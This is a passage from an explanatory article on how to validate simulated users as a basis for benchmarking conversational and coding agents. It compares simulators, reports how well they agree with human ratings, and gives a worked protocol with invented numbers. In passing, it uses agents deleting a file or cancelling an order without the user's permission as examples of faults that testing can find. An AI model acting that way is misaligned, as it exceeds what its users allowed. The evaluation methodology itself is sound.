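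These measures can't reliably pick out individual bad conversations either. A persona score cutoff strict enough to exclude 95% of replays with a damaged goal, constraints, style, language or role would also exclude 90% of undamaged replays.

### Six simulators on the same sessions

The researchers next scored six simulators on 351 real sessions. Three of the simulators used the researchers' own profiles with different models. The reference ranking of nine agents came from real users' reactions in other sessions, about 1,000 per agent.

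| Simulator | Agent ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-Bench with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator came closest to the reference ranking, with a tau of 0.67 compared with 0.44 for the profile with Sonnet 5. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the two simulators ordered 30 and 26 pairs the same way as the reference, a difference of only four pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions behind both the reference and simulated rankings, so any consistent mistake it makes could raise the agreement between them.

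### Agreement with human ratings

Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the user on the same tasks and separately rated the assistants. The best simulators also received a profile of the person, including how long their messages were and how they asked for clarification.

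These are Spearman correlations between the human ratings and those from the best simulator for each task:

| What the correlation compares | Maths tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups, by assistant and type of task | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The paper's headline figures come from the middle row, but the last row is more relevant to a builder who wants to rank assistants. On documents, people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was little difference to detect. The other two, both small Phi-3 models, did noticeably worse. Pearson's correlation, which reflects the size of gaps, was 0.93 for the same nine assistants. The simulator could therefore identify the weak assistants without putting the good ones in the right order.

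The model that rates the conversations also causes some of the disagreement. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents across the 27 groups. For tutoring, replacing the human user with a simulator lowered the correlation only to 0.77.

The profiles may have made the agreement look better than it would be with new assistants. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from a person's conversation with one assistant, so if a poor tutor confused a student, the student's profile might describe them as unsure. The grudge in the damage test is an extreme version of this problem.

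A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a human one. But the project that tested the simulators spent about $50,000 on model calls for all its experiments and $10,000 on collecting the human conversations.

### An agent that is bad on purpose

A simulator can match human behaviour with one agent and react wrongly to another. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,146 conversations between 897 paid participants and a clothes-shopping assistant. About a fifth of the tasks went to a deliberately bad version, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched poorly. Participants later marked how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, and average satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

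The researchers gave one simulator examples of similar human conversations at each turn and trained another on human conversations. For this test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good assistant. With the bad assistant, both simulators showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. They came closer to human behaviour than a simulator with only a prompt, even though that prompt stated that a lack of progress would worsen the user's mood.

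A language model judged the frustration from the text, which is unreliable. Its judgments had a Kendall's tau of only 0.17 with what participants reported feeling, and human observers' judgments had a tau of 0.12. The test also used a single, obviously bad assistant, whereas agents in a benchmark may differ much more subtly. The simulated users were still easy to recognise, as a trained detector gave their conversations an average 0.4% chance of being human.

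### Corrections at the right moment

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2026) describes a system that helps coding agents remember corrections. In the main experiments, simulated users decide after each response whether the agent needs correcting. The researchers validated this procedure against real users' correction histories, which tests whether a simulated user corrects the agent when the real user did.

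A builder can run a similar test by showing the simulator a recorded conversation up to a certain point and asking for the next message. The builder can then report how many real corrections the simulator reproduces and how many of its own corrections match real ones. These measures are better than overall agreement. If people corrected the agent after 10 of 100 responses, a simulator that never corrected anything would agree with them 90% of the time. Some of the simulator's unmatched corrections may still be reasonable, because people overlook mistakes.

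Finding suitable examples can take a lot of searching. For a separate experiment, Zhou, Guo and colleagues found 142 usable corrections in 32 very long transcripts, all from one person.

### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Agent A is better than agent B | People and simulated users put agents of similar ability in the same order |
| Agent A succeeds with about 70% of people | Success rates with people on comparable tasks, at each level of difficulty |
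| Agent A has a particular fault | A conversation that shows the fault, and a check that the user didn't cause it |

If a simulator error raises every agent's score equally, the benchmark overestimates how well agents would do with people, but comparisons between agents are unaffected. An error that raises some agents' scores slightly more than others' can make those comparisons wrong while barely changing the estimate of success with people.

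Finding faults requires the least realism. If an agent deletes a file without permission, the fault is real even if no person would have written the simulated user's messages. The builder needs to confirm that the simulated user never gave permission, so how well it follows its instructions matters more than how natural it sounds. The builder would again need data from people to estimate how often the fault would occur in practice. SWE-Together's finding that annotators couldn't reliably tell its simulated users from real ones isn't enough to support any of these claims, because a convincing simulated user can still approve bad work.

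### A worked protocol

Suppose a builder has 165 customer-service tasks and wants to know whether agent A is better than agent B.

1. Write down the claim and the result that would support it before running anything.
2. Choose three simulators that use models from different companies, and read 50 conversations from each to check that the user follows its instructions.
3. Damage the simulators in ways that threaten the claim, such as favouring A or approving broken work. Damage a tenth of the conversations, then a quarter, then all of them. Someone who didn't choose the quality measures should choose the damage.
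4. Add a deliberately weakened version of A. Every simulator should rank it below the normal version.
5. Run A and B with each simulator on every task, which takes 990 conversations.
6. Have people attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks with each agent, using different people for A and B so that nobody repeats a task. At SimulatorArena's costs, these 200 conversations would come to about $1,200.

The builder can then use the human sample to correct the simulated scores. For each agent, the corrected success rate is

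$$\hat{p} = S_{165} + (H_{100} - S_{100})$$

where *S* is the average success rate with the simulators, *H* is the rate with people, and the subscripts give the number of tasks. Here is an invented set of results:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators, all 165 tasks | 74% | 68% | 6 |
| Simulators, the 100 shared tasks | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| People, the same 100 tasks | 66% | 64% | 2 |
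| Corrected estimate | 65% | 64% | 1 |

Agent A scored nine points higher with the simulators than with people, and Agent B scored four points higher. Each agent needs its own correction, because subtracting the same amount from both scores would leave the six-point gap between them unchanged.

The human sample is too small to settle which agent is better. If the two agents' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error on the two-point human gap is about nine points either way. The builder can therefore report A's lead only for simulated users. Under the same assumptions, the builder would need about 500 human conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point gap, so several people would have to attempt each task.

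The simulated conversations would still be useful for finding faults. If A cancels an order without asking in 5 of its 495 conversations, the builder can read all five and check what the user said. The human sample might not contain this fault. If it occurs in 1% of conversations with people, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no example.
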